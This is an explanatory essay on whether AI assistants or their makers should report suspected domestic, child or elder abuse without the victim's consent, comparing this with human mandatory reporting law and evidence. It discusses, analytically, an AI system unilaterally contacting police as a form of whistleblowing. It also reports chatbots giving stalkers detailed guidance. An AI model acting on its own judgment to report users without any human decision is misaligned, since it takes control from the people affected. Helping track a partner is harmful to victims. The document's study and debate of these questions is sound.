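# Whether AI Systems Should Report Suspected Abuse to Authorities or Other Outside Parties

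## What it means for an AI system to report abuse

People tell AI systems about violence at home, and some of these systems are in the home, in speakers that the whole household talks to. Reporting abuse here means passing information about suspected abuse to an outside party without needing the agreement of the victim, the person who is or may be abused. For decades, doctors, teachers and social workers have had to decide when to report, often under a legal duty. Whether an AI system or the company that runs it should report abuse is a much newer question. In the case people most often bring up when discussing it, probably no AI system reported anything.

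On July 2, 2017, a man was house-sitting with his girlfriend and her daughter in Tijeras, New Mexico. According to the authorities, he accused his girlfriend of cheating, threatened to kill her and hit her in the face with a handgun. He also asked her, "Did you call the sheriff?" The Bernalillo County Sheriff's Office later said in a statement that this question had prompted "a smart home device known as 'Alexa'", Amazon's voice assistant, to contact law enforcement. BuzzFeed News quoted the statement in *Did Amazon's Alexa Really Call The Cops During A Domestic Dispute?* The sheriff said the technology had "definitely helped save a mother and her child".

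Amazon said its device could not have made the call. Alexa did not support calls to 911, the American emergency number, and the company told BuzzFeed News that the words "call the sheriff" would not have triggered one either. When KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, asked Alexa to call 911, the reply was to use a mobile or landline phone. The other possible device was a Google speaker. Early news reports had named a Google Home, according to PhoneArena's *Smart speaker calls cops to break up a domestic disturbance*, and the criminal complaint mentions both an "Alexis" and a "Google smart radio". But Google's hands-free calling was not yet available on any device, as CBS News reported in *Amazon's Alexa credited with possibly lifesaving 911 call*.

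Neither speaker could have dialled 911 on its own, but one might have done so through a telephone. ABA Journal's *Amazon disputes report that Alexa called 911 during a domestic assault* gives two such explanations. A spokeswoman for the sheriff's office later said that Alexa had worked together with the home phone system. Glenn Platt, who directs interactive media studies at Miami University in Ohio, suggested that an Amazon speaker could have set off a phone that had "sheriff" among its contacts. The sheriff's office also backed away from its account, telling KIRO 7 that the use of Alexa was "presumed" and that it was "unknown" whether Alexa had been involved. Nobody has shown which explanation, if either, is correct.

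Another problem with the story is that the woman yells "Alexa, call 911" on the 911 recording. If a device obeyed her, she was calling for help and using the device as a telephone. If it reacted to the man's question, it mistook a question for a command. Either way, the device did not conclude that a woman was in danger and decide to tell someone. Yet *If You See Something, Say Something* (Zenor, 2021), a law review article on whether AI in the home could have a duty to report, opens with the stronger version of the story, in which investigators discover that Alexa had called, and mentions the doubt only in a footnote. Zenor concedes that Alexa did not decide to call on its own, and he is mainly interested in a hypothetical assistant that "sensed danger and recognized a duty to call the authorities on its own".

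After the call, emergency operators rang the woman back. She told the authorities that the man saw the caller ID, threw her to the floor and kicked her in the face and stomach, CBS News reported. Deputies then came, and she and the child got out alive. The call led to the rescue but also to a second assault, and any proposal for machines to report abuse must account for both.

### Which abuse, and how a system comes to suspect it

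Discussions of abuse and AI assistants most often concern partner violence. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026) uses the World Health Organization's definition, which covers any behaviour by a current or former partner that causes physical, sexual or psychological harm. The definition includes former partners because leaving does not always end the abuse. Child abuse covers physical, sexual and emotional harm to a child, as well as neglect, usually by a parent or other carer. Relatives or carers can abuse or neglect elderly and dependent adults in the same ways, and may also take their money.

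The importance of the victim's consent depends on who the victim is. A small child can hardly judge whether calling the authorities is wise, but an adult victim of partner violence usually can, and often knows better than any outsider what the partner will do next. Dependent adults fall somewhere between, depending on how far they can still make their own decisions.

An AI system may suspect abuse because the victim tells it. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) cites figures showing that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had reached roughly 10% of the world's adults by July 2025, and that more than 70% of consumer messages to it were unrelated to work. El Diario NY's *Así responde y te guía ChatGPT ante un episodio de violencia doméstica* (2025) gives "my partner is hitting me, what do I do" as a typical request for help from victims. Some of these conversations lead victims to human services.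 Gabrielle Shaw, head of the British charity the National Association of People Abused in Childhood, says in Irish Examiner's *ChatGPT driving rise in reports of ‘satanic’ organised ritual abuse, say experts* that callers to its support line now say ChatGPT referred them. No one seems to have counted how many victims confide in a chatbot and seek no other help.

The abuser may also reveal the abuse to the system, though rarely by confessing. He is more likely to ask how to read someone's messages or find out where she is. A report by academics at Durham, Lucerne and Swansea universities found that chatbots intensify stalking by giving detailed and personalised guidance, according to Nation.Cymru's *AI chatbots are fuelling new forms of violence against women and girls*. People have long treated what happens between partners as private, and *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* argues that chatbots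 do the same, refusing less readily when a request concerns a partner than when it concerns a stranger.

An AI system may also come to suspect abuse from sound, messages or account activity, without anyone telling it. Zenor points out that voice assistants listen continuously for the word that activates them. Amazon's *Alexa Emergency Assist* describes a paid service that also detects smoke alarms, carbon monoxide alarms and breaking glass, and sends an alert to the customer's phone. The service may have trouble telling a burglar breaking in from someone throwing a plate at a wall. Some abuse is itself carried out through software. *Abusers increasingly use AI and smart devices to control victims, charity warns*, in The News International, reports that Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, has seen abusers track women through smartwatches and fitness trackers and control their lights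 and heating through smart home systems. Refuge counted 829 women in its most complex technology cases in the last three months of 2025, up 62%.

An AI system may be unable to tell financial abuse from an ordinary household arrangement. Ipsos surveyed more than 1,990 women and girls aged 16 to 24 in the UK for the charity Surviving Economic Abuse. LBC's *Digital financial products used as ‘weapons of abuse’ against women and girls* reports that in the previous year, 12% had had a current or former partner keep log-in details from them, such as an online banking password, and 7% said an abuser had borrowed in their name, either without asking or when they were too frightened to say no. An assistant inside a banking app could notice that one person's passwords, spending and loans all run through another person's phone, but it would notice the same thing in a household where one partner does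 the finances because the other hates doing them.

### One household, two users

In a hypothetical case, Robin and Sam live together and share a household assistant that runs on a speaker and on both their phones. Robin asks it to forward Sam's messages and to keep a log of when Sam leaves the house. A few days later, at one in the morning, Sam asks it what symptoms to watch for after a blow to the head.

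A shared assistant is realistic. Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features* says that everyone in the home can use its new assistant once someone has opted in. The example is hard because each request is weak evidence alone but the two together are much stronger, and only the assistant, or the company with access to its records, has seen both. Robin's request might come from a couple who run a business together and want one inbox. Sam may have walked into a cupboard door. Together, the requests suggest that a controlling partner has become violent, but that reading could be wrong, even about who is in danger. Robin might be afraid of Sam and want to know when it is safe to pack. The assistant also may not know for certain who was speaking at one in the morning.

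### Who could report, and to whom

An assistant that correctly suspects abuse could use its own tools to report it, by sending an email, filling in a web form or placing a call. A report is unilateral when an AI system decides on it and sends it with no human decision in between. Researchers have begun to discuss such conduct as a form of whistleblowing, for example in *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026). Ordinary home speakers mostly lack the means to make such a report. Nine years after the New Mexico case, Amazon's *What is Alexa Emergency Assist?* still warns that Alexa does not by default support calls to emergency numbers. An AI agent with access to somebody's email account already has the means, whatever its makers intended it for.

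The company that runs the assistant could report instead. Software usually flags a conversation, and an employee reviews it before the company shares anything outside. OpenAI follows this process and notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Companies call this kind of report to police a law enforcement referral. The reviewers look for users who may carry out violence, so the procedure fits Robin's requests better than Sam's question.

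Finally, Sam could make the call and the assistant could help. Subscribers to Amazon's emergency service say "call for help" to reach a human agent, who can request police, fire or ambulance. Google's home app has an emergency calling feature, but only for the registered address, under a Google policy of October 2025. With these services, the person in danger decides when to call and the system connects them.

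Who receives a report matters at least as much as who sends it. Police can come quickly and make an arrest, but when they arrive at a home both partners share, the violent one may well conclude that the other one talked. Child protection services have powers over the whole family, including over where a child lives, so a parent who is also a victim may dread a report meant to help. The National Domestic Violence Hotline in the United States instead offers confidential support from trained advocates by phone, chat and text at any hour, and has an AI chat called Ruth for people who cannot reach an advocate. An advocate can help a victim make a safety plan, which sets out steps for staying safe whether the victim stays or leaves.

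Parents are an obvious choice to receive a report about a teenage user, but a terrible one if a parent is the abuser. OpenAI's parental controls can notify a parent that a teenager is in acute distress without showing the conversation. A violent father would still learn from the notice that his child has been talking.

A trusted contact, someone a user has named in advance to be alerted if the user seems to be in danger, is safer if the person in danger chose the contact. Home devices don't guarantee that. When anyone in the household asks Alexa to call for help, the device tries to reach the emergency contact already set up, according to Amazon's *What Is an Alexa Emergency Contact?* If Robin set up the speaker, Sam's call for help may go to Robin's brother. The paid service also automatically notifies up to 25 contacts when somebody places an emergency call, and again when the call ends.

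### From general information to a unilateral report

The assistant and its maker have many options between doing nothing and having the assistant call the police on its own. The table orders them by how much control over the matter each takes away from Sam.

| Response | What it would mean for Sam | Who learns of the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| General information | The assistant lists the warning signs of a head injury and says when to go to hospital | Nobody outside the conversation |
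| Direct question | It asks whether another person caused the injury | Sam, and anyone in earshot |
| Service referral | It tells Sam how to reach a hotline, or connects Sam to one with Sam's agreement | The hotline, if Sam gets in touch |
| Help with the victim's own report | Sam decides to go to the police, and the assistant places the call or helps write the statement | The police, because Sam told them |
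| Alert to a person the victim chose | A friend whom Sam named earlier receives a short message | The friend |
| Company report | Software flags the household's requests, an employee reviews them, and the company notifies the police | Company staff and the police |
| Unilateral report | The assistant contacts the police itself | The police, before any human has checked |

Only the company report and the unilateral report clearly fit the definition of a report given above. The alert to a chosen person is a borderline case, since Sam agreed to it once, perhaps months ago, and may not agree tonight. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an existing feature of this kind for self-harm. An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects signs of serious self-harm risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, trained staff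 review the case, and the contact gets a brief message with no transcript. The feature doesn't cover violence by someone else, so it would not help Sam. It also has to be set up beforehand, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that a person in crisis may struggle to do that.

A response that ranks low in the table can still be unsafe. NYU Tandon's *AI Chatbots Often Give Unsafe or Incomplete Advice to Survivors* concerns people whose abusers use spyware, location tracking or control of their accounts. For them, wrong general advice can itself be dangerous. The direct question is a good one for a nurse to ask in private, but it could do serious harm coming from a speaker in a flat where Robin is in the next room and might overhear. A hotline number in a shared chat history carries a similar risk, because someone else could read it later.

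The assistant also has to respond to Robin's request to forward Sam's messages. It can decline alongside any of the responses in the table, and declining is not a report because no outsider learns anything. It should word the refusal carefully, because if it tells Robin that the request looks like part of a pattern of abuse, Robin may wonder what Sam has been saying to it.

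## How mandatory reporting works for doctors, teachers and social workers

Mandatory reporting is a legal duty to tell the authorities about suspected abuse, and a person under this duty is called a mandated reporter. In California, an emergency room doctor who treats a head injury and suspects an assault must telephone the police, even if the patient objects. A teacher who suspects that a pupil is being hit by her father must also report it. Mandatory reporting is the obvious model for anyone who wants AI systems to report abuse.

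Mandatory reporting laws first covered the abuse of children. In 1962 the American paediatrician C. Henry Kempe and several colleagues argued in "The Battered-Child Syndrome" that parents and other carers were seriously injuring children, and that doctors often missed it because they could not believe parents would do it. X-rays could contradict a parent's story of a single fall by showing fractures at several stages of healing. American states soon began to pass reporting laws, at first aimed mostly at doctors. In 1974 Congress passed the Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act, which gives states federal money on condition that, among other things, they require certain people to report known or suspected child abuse and neglect.

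### From a suspicion to an investigation

States differ on who must report suspected child abuse. *Mandatory Reporting of Child Abuse and Neglect* (Child Welfare Information Gateway, 2023), which surveys state laws as of May 2023, counts about 46 states that name particular professions. All 46 name doctors and nurses, 44 name teachers and 41 name social workers. Some lists are much longer, and seven states include animal control officers. Lawmakers still propose adding new groups. A list of bills from the Governor of California (2025) includes one on talent agents, managers and coaches. In about 17 states, anyone who suspects child abuse must report it. Elsewhere, people without this duty may still choose to report, which is called discretionary reporting.

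Mandated reporters typically must make a report when, in the course of their work, they suspect or have reason to believe that someone has abused or neglected a child. They have to give the facts behind the suspicion, but the suspicion doesn't have to be strong, and they don't have to prove it.

Mandated reporters also have little time to act. In California, a mandated reporter who knows or reasonably suspects abuse must report it by telephone immediately and send a written report within 36 hours, according to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Making and Screening Reports of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2021). Minnesota defines "immediately" as within 24 hours and allows 72 hours, excluding weekends and holidays, for a written report to the police, the sheriff or the child protection agency, according to Child Welfare Information Gateway.

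Many schools and hospitals require staff who suspect abuse to tell the head of the institution first. In nine states, the head or a deputy then makes the report. In ten, the person who suspects abuse must go to the authorities first and tell the institution afterwards. Seventeen states specify by law that no internal policy relieves the original reporter of the duty, so a nurse there whose manager tells her to drop the matter must still report it.

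Professional confidentiality seldom exempts someone from reporting suspected child abuse. Doctor-patient confidentiality is one of the protections that states most often set aside in these cases. Lawyers can usually still keep what clients tell them confidential, and clergy can often do the same with what they hear in confession.

State laws protect anyone who reports in good faith from civil and criminal liability, whether or not they were required to report. In 44 states, the law also specifically bars disclosing the reporter's identity to the alleged abuser, but a father who knows that only the school nurse saw the bruises can still infer who reported him.

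Mandated reporters who stay silent can go to jail. Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Penalties for Failure to Report and False Reporting of Child Abuse* (2019) lists state penalties as of February 2019. In California, the penalty was up to six months in jail, a fine of $1,000, or both. Florida treated a wilful failure to report as a felony with up to five years in prison. In New York, a reporter who knowingly kept quiet also had to pay for the harm that followed. Reporters face no legal consequences for an honest mistake, so a nervous professional has a strong reason to report.

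The agency then sorts the reports. ASPE, the planning office of the US health department, reviewed the states' policy manuals and found the same basic functions in all of them: running a hotline, screening reports, investigating, and assessing how safe the child is. In Washington State, the agency responds to each report it accepts with either an investigation or a family assessment, according to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Making and Screening Reports of Child Abuse and Neglect*. The law can set a low threshold for suspicion because trained people check it afterwards. The next section covers whether children end up better off.

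### Patchier duties for adults

For injured adults, California puts a narrower duty on health practitioners. *Mandated Suspicious Injury Report Instructions* (2024), from the state's emergency services office (Cal OES), tells them to report when they treat a wound or injury caused by a firearm or "assaultive or abusive conduct". They must telephone the local police immediately or as soon as possible, and follow up in writing within two working days. The duty depends on a physical injury, so it does not apply when a patient describes years of threats but has no injury to treat. Public.Law's *Penal Code section 11161* also recommends that doctors record what the patient says about past violence, mark the injuries on a map of the body and refer the patient to local domestic violence services.

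Some California lawmakers want to drop most of this duty. Victims' advocates say it keeps people away from medical care, Local News Matters reports. A 2023 bill would have replaced the police report for adults hurt by domestic or sexual violence with brief counselling and either a referral or a "warm handoff" (a direct connection to an advocate). It failed in committee, according to CalMatters' *AB 1028* (2023). According to CalMatters, a 2024 bill proposed keeping compulsory reports for life-threatening or fatal injuries and making others only at the patient's request.

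Both bills would have kept mandatory reporting for abuse of elderly and dependent adults. Most American states require at least some professionals to report such abuse, usually to an adult protective services agency. These laws treat elderly and dependent adults more like children, although a lucid 80-year-old woman with a violent husband may have the same reasons as Sam for not wanting the police involved.

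State reporting duties for partner violence seem almost arbitrary. *Service Providers' Attitudes Toward Mandatory Reporting of Intimate Partner Violence* (Nordby, Douglas and Vatnar, 2024) lists five states without a mandatory reporting law for domestic violence: Alabama, Louisiana, South Carolina, Washington and Wyoming. Yet Wyoming is one of the states where everyone must report suspected child abuse.

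Norway goes much further, with a penal code that requires everyone in the country, professional or not, to try to prevent severe or repeated partner violence that is certainly or most likely happening or about to happen. Nordby, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Compliance with mandatory reporting of intimate partner violence among professionals in Norway*, explain that people can meet this duty by going to the police or "through other means", which the law does not specify. The duty applies even to people bound by confidentiality, and neglecting it is a crime. It applies only while someone can still prevent the violence or its consequences, and the law excuses people who could not act without exposing themselves, their close relatives or an innocent person to prosecution or danger.

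A Norwegian nurse could therefore help a woman into a shelter instead of calling the police. But this gives her more legal responsibility, because she has to make sure she has averted the violence. California's injury-reporting law doesn't offer this option. Norway's threshold for reporting is also far higher than the "reasonably suspects" standard in California's child protection law.

### What Norwegian professionals did with the duty

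The two Norwegian papers appear to draw on the same survey, so they do not count as independent evidence. Between March 2022 and January 2023, the researchers presented their project at professional meetings and asked attendees to fill in a long questionnaire. The attitudes paper covers 374 people from the police, child welfare, emergency care, women's and family shelters, and two services that treat violent people.

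Nearly all respondents supported the duty in principle. Nordby and colleagues found that 93% completely agreed that averting severe violence must come before a client's confidentiality. About 91% disagreed that involving the police only makes things worse, and 80% disagreed that a patient's wishes should determine whether they report.

Their own conduct was less uniform. About 29% had at least once gone along with a victim who did not want them to report or intervene, even though they were unsure whether the victim understood the danger. A third had let a victim or perpetrator go home to persistent violence. About 42% had reported at least once without the client's consent, and 46% never had. These answers do not prove that anyone broke the law, since a professional who did not call the police may have averted the violence in another way. The boundary between the duty and the law on health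 personnel was unclear to 36%, and another 35% said they did not know or that the question did not apply.

Professionals who had handled more cases were generally less sceptical of the duty to report, and emergency staff were the most sceptical group. The survey can't show whether experience reduces scepticism, and its scepticism score excluded the roughly 30% of the sample who answered "I don't know" to any of its items. The result for emergency staff is still suggestive, because they see every kind of patient and encounter partner violence only occasionally, and a general chatbot is in much the same position.

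For the compliance paper, Nordby and colleagues excluded 17 people who had never had a severe case and compared the remaining 357. Professionals who thought the duty applied to more victims' cases were more likely to have reported. Those who thought others obey the law had much higher odds of having reported with the client's consent (an odds ratio of 3.4).

Surprisingly, professionals who felt surer of the legal criteria had higher odds of having gone along, in the past year, with a victim's wish not to report (odds ratio 2.7, confidence interval 1.0 to 7.0). The estimate is imprecise, and the researchers warn that some of their findings will be due to chance because they ran so many tests. The questionnaire also measured confidence, not knowledge. Still, people who know the law well may also know how much discretion it gives them. If so, reporting more often doesn't make someone a better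 professional, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to turn the duty into a rule for software.

### A teacher, a chatbot and a kitchen speaker

Mandatory reporting relies on several things that professionals have and lawmakers rarely need to mention. The table compares professionals with three kinds of AI system on each of these.

| What the duty relies on | Teacher or doctor | General chatbot | Shared household assistant | AI system in a school or clinic |
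|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Courses on the signs of abuse and how to report it, compulsory in 23 states | Wide knowledge of published advice, but no supervised cases | The same | The same, plus the institution's own procedures |
| Licence | Usually, and misconduct can end a career | None | None | None, but the staff around it have them |
| Known client | Yes | An account, which may carry a false name or have several users | Several people, whom it may confuse | Usually, through school or patient records |
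| Known jurisdiction | Yes | Often only a rough location | Usually, if the registered address is right | Yes |
| Chance to observe and follow up | Can see a bruise and ask again next week | Only what the user types, says or uploads, and the user may not return | Hears a lot, but can rarely be sure of privacy | Through the staff |
| Colleagues to consult | Yes | Company reviewers, if software flags the conversation | The same, at most | Yes |

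A chatbot may well have more information about the documented signs of abuse than a newly qualified teacher, but it has little evidence to apply it to. A teacher who hears that a pupil "fell off her bike" can look at the bruise, remember last month's bruise and notice that the girl flinches when her stepfather arrives. A chatbot receives only the explanation. It can ask a follow-up question, and some systems remember earlier conversations, but it can't check the answer against anything outside its conversations.

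Reporting duties vary by jurisdiction. A doctor learns one set of rules and works under it for years, but a chatbot may not know which rules apply. If a woman tells it that her husband has threatened her, she may live in Norway, where everyone has a duty to avert severe violence, or in Wyoming, where no law requires a report of domestic violence. She may also be travelling or using software that hides her location. To follow local law, the chatbot would need to know where she is, but asking a frightened person for her address is a poor way to start the conversation.

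Colleagues help professionals decide doubtful cases. Nordby and colleagues describe interviews about reporting child abuse with 18 Israeli health professionals, all of whom valued discussing cases with supervisors and colleagues. Some were anxious about making the wrong decision and harming the child. An AI company's reviewers have never met the family, so they can check little beyond how the software interpreted a flagged conversation.

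The household assistant is in the worst position. It may hear more of Robin and Sam's life than any doctor will, but it can't ask Robin to wait outside and then talk to Sam alone, as a doctor can.

### Whether the analogy holds

Mandatory reporting exists because abuse happens in private and the few outsiders who see signs of it tend not to act. Supporters of a similar duty for AI systems can point out that an assistant may be the only one a person has told about abuse, and a rule that binds only doctors and teachers would not cover that case.

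Supporters of a fixed reporting duty for AI systems can also argue that it would remove the hesitation Kempe complained of in doctors, because software does not fear facing parents after a report. In the first round of the Norwegian compliance analysis, professionals who expected a report to make their work harder afterwards had about half the odds of having made one, though the link disappeared once the researchers took other factors into account. Nordby and colleagues also cite research on partner homicides in Norway over about 30 years, which found that someone had passed on an identified risk of violence in only 20% of cases.

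Bias is a related worry. Illinois and New York require mandated reporter training to cover implicit bias, presumably because their lawmakers believe some families come under suspicion more easily than others. An AI system could apply one written threshold to everyone, which would be an improvement if it interpreted all families' words equally well. But a biased system would apply its bias to millions of conversations.

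One argument against comparing AI systems to mandated reporters is that human reporters can often keep helping after they make the report. A teacher who reports a father will probably see his daughter the next day. She can tell the investigator what the girl said and how she looked, and she can notice if things get worse. About 19 states require mandated reporters to give their names and contact details, and states find that knowing who is reporting helps their investigations. A chatbot can supply a transcript, but it has not seen the child and will not see her after the report.

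The duty also has limits that would disappear if it applied to software. Doctors and teachers must report what they suspect from their work with particular people, but they aren't expected to look for abuse elsewhere. A company with the same duty over all its users would have to scan every conversation for signs of abuse, since it could hardly claim not to have noticed something its own system had processed. The penalty would also have to fall on the company, because a court can't punish a chatbot. If the company were fined for every missed case and immune from liability for honest mistakes, it would set its software to report on very little evidence.

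Six American states already list computer technicians as mandated reporters, an example that favours the sceptics. In five of those states, a technician who comes across a sexual image of a child must report it. Such an image is illegal in itself. The law does not require the technician to read a customer's messages and work out whether the marriage is violent, which is the judgement that Robin's and Sam's requests would call for.

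The case against AI reporting seems stronger for general chatbots and household assistants. The assistant may be the only one Sam tells, which is a good reason for it to respond well and perhaps to try hard to get Sam to talk to a person, but that doesn't mean it can do a teacher's job. The objections are much weaker for an AI system in a school or clinic, because the institution knows who the child or patient is and which law applies, and has staff who can follow up.

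### Alerting the professional

Suppose a school uses a tutoring program, and a ten-year-old girl types that she doesn't want to go home because her stepfather "gets angry and then it hurts". The program could alert her teacher, who would decide what to do. The alert would not be a report, since the information stays inside the school. Some states already have a similar process, in which a staff member tells the principal and the principal makes the report.

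The teacher would have less choice than it sounds, because once she has read the girl's words she may well have a reasonable suspicion, and then she must report at once or risk prosecution. Since the law also protects her if she makes an honest mistake, she may pass on even alerts that she thinks are wrong. An alert with only a "high risk" rating would be the worst kind, because she could neither check the rating nor safely ignore it. The alert should include what the girl wrote and what came just before it, so that the teacher can judge the words herself.

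An alert to the school should go to a named person. In a Norwegian interview study that Nordby and colleagues describe, child welfare workers wrongly believed that the duty to report partner violence fell on others in their organisation. Sending an alert to a shared inbox can easily lead to the same mistake. The school also needs a second recipient in case the first is on holiday or related to the suspected abuser.

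With those precautions, a school should probably have such alerts. The girl is a child, her teacher already has a duty to report, and without an alert no adult at the school would read the plea for help she sent to its program. Pupils should know beforehand that staff may see what they write. Some will then write less, but if the program lets a child believe she is confiding in secret and then alerts her teacher, she will learn not to confide again.

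An adult patient is a harder case. Suppose Sam arrives at a Californian clinic with a head injury and tells its intake chatbot that Robin caused it. If the chatbot alerts the doctor and the doctor treats the injury, the doctor must call the police, even though Sam did not mean to prompt a report. In Norway, the same doctor might be able to arrange a place in a shelter instead. Californian clinics that use such chatbots should have them explain the doctor's duty before asking how an injury happened, so that patients can decide what to disclose.

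## What mandatory reporting does for children

The case for reporting abuse without the victim's consent is strongest for children, because a baby can't tell anyone what is happening and even a seven-year-old who tells someone can't move out. *Physical abuse of young children reported by medical professionals* reports that 24 infants per 100,000 died from maltreatment in the United States in 2023, and that 42% of those deaths involved physical abuse.

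Researchers know a fair amount about whether reporting laws help agencies find abused children, but very little about whether the children are better off afterwards.

### Whether a duty to report finds more abuse

The best evidence for reporting laws comes from Western Australia, where certain professionals have had to report child sexual abuse since January 1, 2009. In *Impact of a new mandatory reporting law on reporting and identification* (2016), Ben Mathews, Xing Ju Lee and Rosana Norman compared the three years before the law with the four years after it. Reports rose substantially, and so did the number of substantiated reports, meaning those the investigating agency found to be supported by evidence. The rise in substantiated reports suggests that the law did more than make professionals nervous, since nervousness alone would probably have produced many more reports but hardly any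 more substantiated ones.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a scandal in the news that makes everyone more alert. Victoria is a useful check because its reporting duty was already more than a decade old when Western Australia's began. *Reports of child sexual abuse of boys and girls* (Mathews, Bromfield and colleagues, 2017) covers 20 years of reports in Victoria. Reports with a positive outcome (a substantiation, a finding of harm or a referral to services) increased twelve-fold for boys and nearly five-fold for girls. Most of the increase came between 2009 and 2012, and the researchers attributed it to a mixture of social, political and agency-related causes. Some of Western Australia's rise might therefore have happened without the law. But other research compared the two states and also looked at physical abuse, which Western Australia's new duty didn't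 cover. It still attributed a substantial increase in reports of sexual abuse to the duty, so the duty probably did bring more abuse to light.

Extending the duty to report to every adult looks less useful. Ho, Gross and Bettencourt (2017), in *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse*, used national data on 204,414 American children reported for physical abuse in 2013 to compare states and territories where everyone must report with those where only some people must. A universal duty was not associated with identifying more children at risk of physical abuse, according to the summary in Penn LDI's *Preventing child abuse*.

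One possible reason is that most people don't know the rules. Walsh and Jones, in *A statewide study of the public's knowledge of child abuse reporting laws*, telephoned 509 randomly chosen adults in a state where everyone has a duty to report, and only one in four answered at least five of six questions correctly. Another possible reason is that neighbours and relatives may be worse than professionals at judging what they see. Some research suggests that agencies are more likely to substantiate reports from professionals.

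An AI company could easily learn the reporting rules, so the public's ignorance of them is no reason to expect the company's reports to fail. But a general chatbot has even less evidence than a neighbour, who may at least see the child. The disappointing result for universal duties therefore seems the better guide to how reports from general chatbots would turn out, and the Western Australian result the better guide for an AI system in a school where teachers act on what it flags.

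Even among doctors, a legal duty to report may have less effect than lawmakers hope. *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians* (Berthold, Clemens and colleagues, 2022) compared American paediatricians with German ones, who have no mandatory reporting law, and concluded that doctors' own inconsistencies influenced their reporting more than legislation did.

### Why an unsubstantiated report may still be right

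Agencies do not substantiate most reports. *Lyme Disease Misinterpreted as Child Abuse* cites an older American estimate that one in seven suspected cases is substantiated. Still, *Educating early childhood care and education providers to improve knowledge and attitudes*, from 2017, puts the number of children involved in substantiated cases of abuse or neglect at more than 680,000 a year.

The six out of seven reports that agencies don't substantiate may include cases of real abuse. An agency can fail to substantiate abuse because it never investigates, because it has too little information to establish harm, or because it can't show that maltreatment caused the harm. Suppose a girl tells her teacher that her stepfather hits her, then denies it when an investigator visits and her stepfather is in the next room. The bruise has faded and nobody else saw anything. The agency closes the case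 as unsubstantiated, although the girl told her teacher the truth.

A false report is one where no abuse took place. Someone may have lied, perhaps in a custody dispute, or made an honest mistake, such as taking the effects of Lyme disease for signs of abuse. The substantiation rate doesn't distinguish false reports from reports of real abuse that investigators couldn't substantiate. If one in seven reports is substantiated, and a quarter of the rest also concern real abuse, then about 36% of all reports are correct. The quarter is an assumption, and the true figure can't be determined from the agency's files.

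Counting how many of an AI system's reports an agency substantiates is not enough to show that the system is accurate or that it is useless. A company also should not treat unsubstantiated reports as harmless. The article on Lyme disease cites an account of children spending up to a year in foster care while an investigation was pending.

### What families say about reports

There is very little evidence from the children whom mandatory reporting laws are meant to protect. *Children's and caregivers' perspectives about mandatory reporting of child maltreatment* (McTavish, Kimber and colleagues, 2019) reviews 35 articles based on interviews and similar methods. The articles cover 821 caregivers, 50 adults who had suffered abuse as children, and only 28 children and adolescents, all of them Palestinians in a single article about sexual abuse and Israeli social policy.

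The caregivers were mostly mothers, and many of them used drugs or had violent partners. Fear of reports, or of what would follow them, appears in 31 of the 35 articles. In 12 of them, caregivers avoided services because of this fear, and in seven they kept important information from professionals. "I was afraid that if I told, my children would be taken away," one mother said. In six articles, fear also led caregivers to make sure they never missed an appointment, so that no one would have a reason to report them.

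Fourteen articles describe bad experiences with child protection services after a report, and three describe good ones. The good experiences involved practical help, such as a referral to a food programme or to an advocate for victims of partner violence. Some parents said there was less shouting and spanking at home. Some mothers who had already recognised that their child was being maltreated were relieved to get support.

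These counts show how often a theme came up in articles, so they don't measure what share of reports help or harm. Many of the articles were about mothers with particular reasons to fear the authorities. An earlier synthesis by the same group, on mandated reporters' own experiences, has the same limitation. It also contained many more bad experiences than good ones. The bad ones included abuse that got worse after a report and foster homes that reporters thought were worse than the family home.

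Neither synthesis found good research on what happens to children in the long run. McTavish and colleagues write that nobody has yet shown that any specific reporting law reduces repeated maltreatment or improves children's well-being. This doesn't show that the laws fail, since a trial that barred some teachers from reporting abuse would be hard to run. But the gap is remarkable after some sixty years of such laws, and anyone proposing to extend them to software should be cautious about claiming benefits.

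Reporting affects some families more than others. All 14 articles that mentioned income described most of their participants as poor. In the United States, agencies investigate Black families more often than white ones, and most reported children are reported for neglect, which can be hard to tell from poverty. An AI system would have the same difficulty telling them apart, with less information. If a boy tells a homework assistant that there is no dinner until Friday, his mother may be spending the money on drugs, or she may be waiting for her wages. In the second case the family needs groceries, and a visit from an investigator could make the mother afraid to ask anyone for them.

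Families from migrant minorities may be especially wary. *Domestic and Family Violence Affecting Children and Young People*, a review of Australian research, found that young people who knew about mandatory reporting were sometimes put off seeking help. Pregnant girls avoided antenatal care and avoided seeing doctors after violence at home. Yet the review also describes children who reported their own families and asked to be taken away, which is what other children feared.

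### Reforms in opposite directions

Some American states are trying to send fewer families to an investigator. Washington State's family assessments, mentioned in the previous section, are one way to do this after a report arrives. Others want professionals to offer help before they report. A California task force on this is called Mandated Reporting to Community Supporting. One mother in McTavish and colleagues' synthesis also said that doctors should offer a woman help before reporting her.

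An increase in investigations does not necessarily mean that more children are being abused. The Comprehensive Addiction and Recovery Act of 2016 required states to begin reporting certain infants exposed to drugs before birth. *Physical abuse of young children reported by medical professionals* notes that researchers have suggested that this expansion was a key reason for the apparent rise in investigations that began with reports from medical professionals.

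England and Wales have long relied mainly on professional guidance, with narrow exceptions such as a duty to report female genital mutilation of minors. *Disclosure of non-recent (historic) childhood sexual abuse* recounts that the government consulted on mandatory reporting of child abuse in 2016 and decided against it. The Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse recommended a broader duty in 2022, and the government's 2025 Crime and Policing Bill included a duty to report child sexual abuse, aimed at adults who work with children.

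The two movements conflict less than they appear to because they mostly address different problems. The English proposal concerns sexual abuse, where delay can expose the child to more abuse and material help such as food can't replace protection. The American reformers are mostly worried about neglect and poverty. An AI system that applied a single "child abuse" rule to both would handle at least one of them badly.

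### Whether children would rather tell a chatbot

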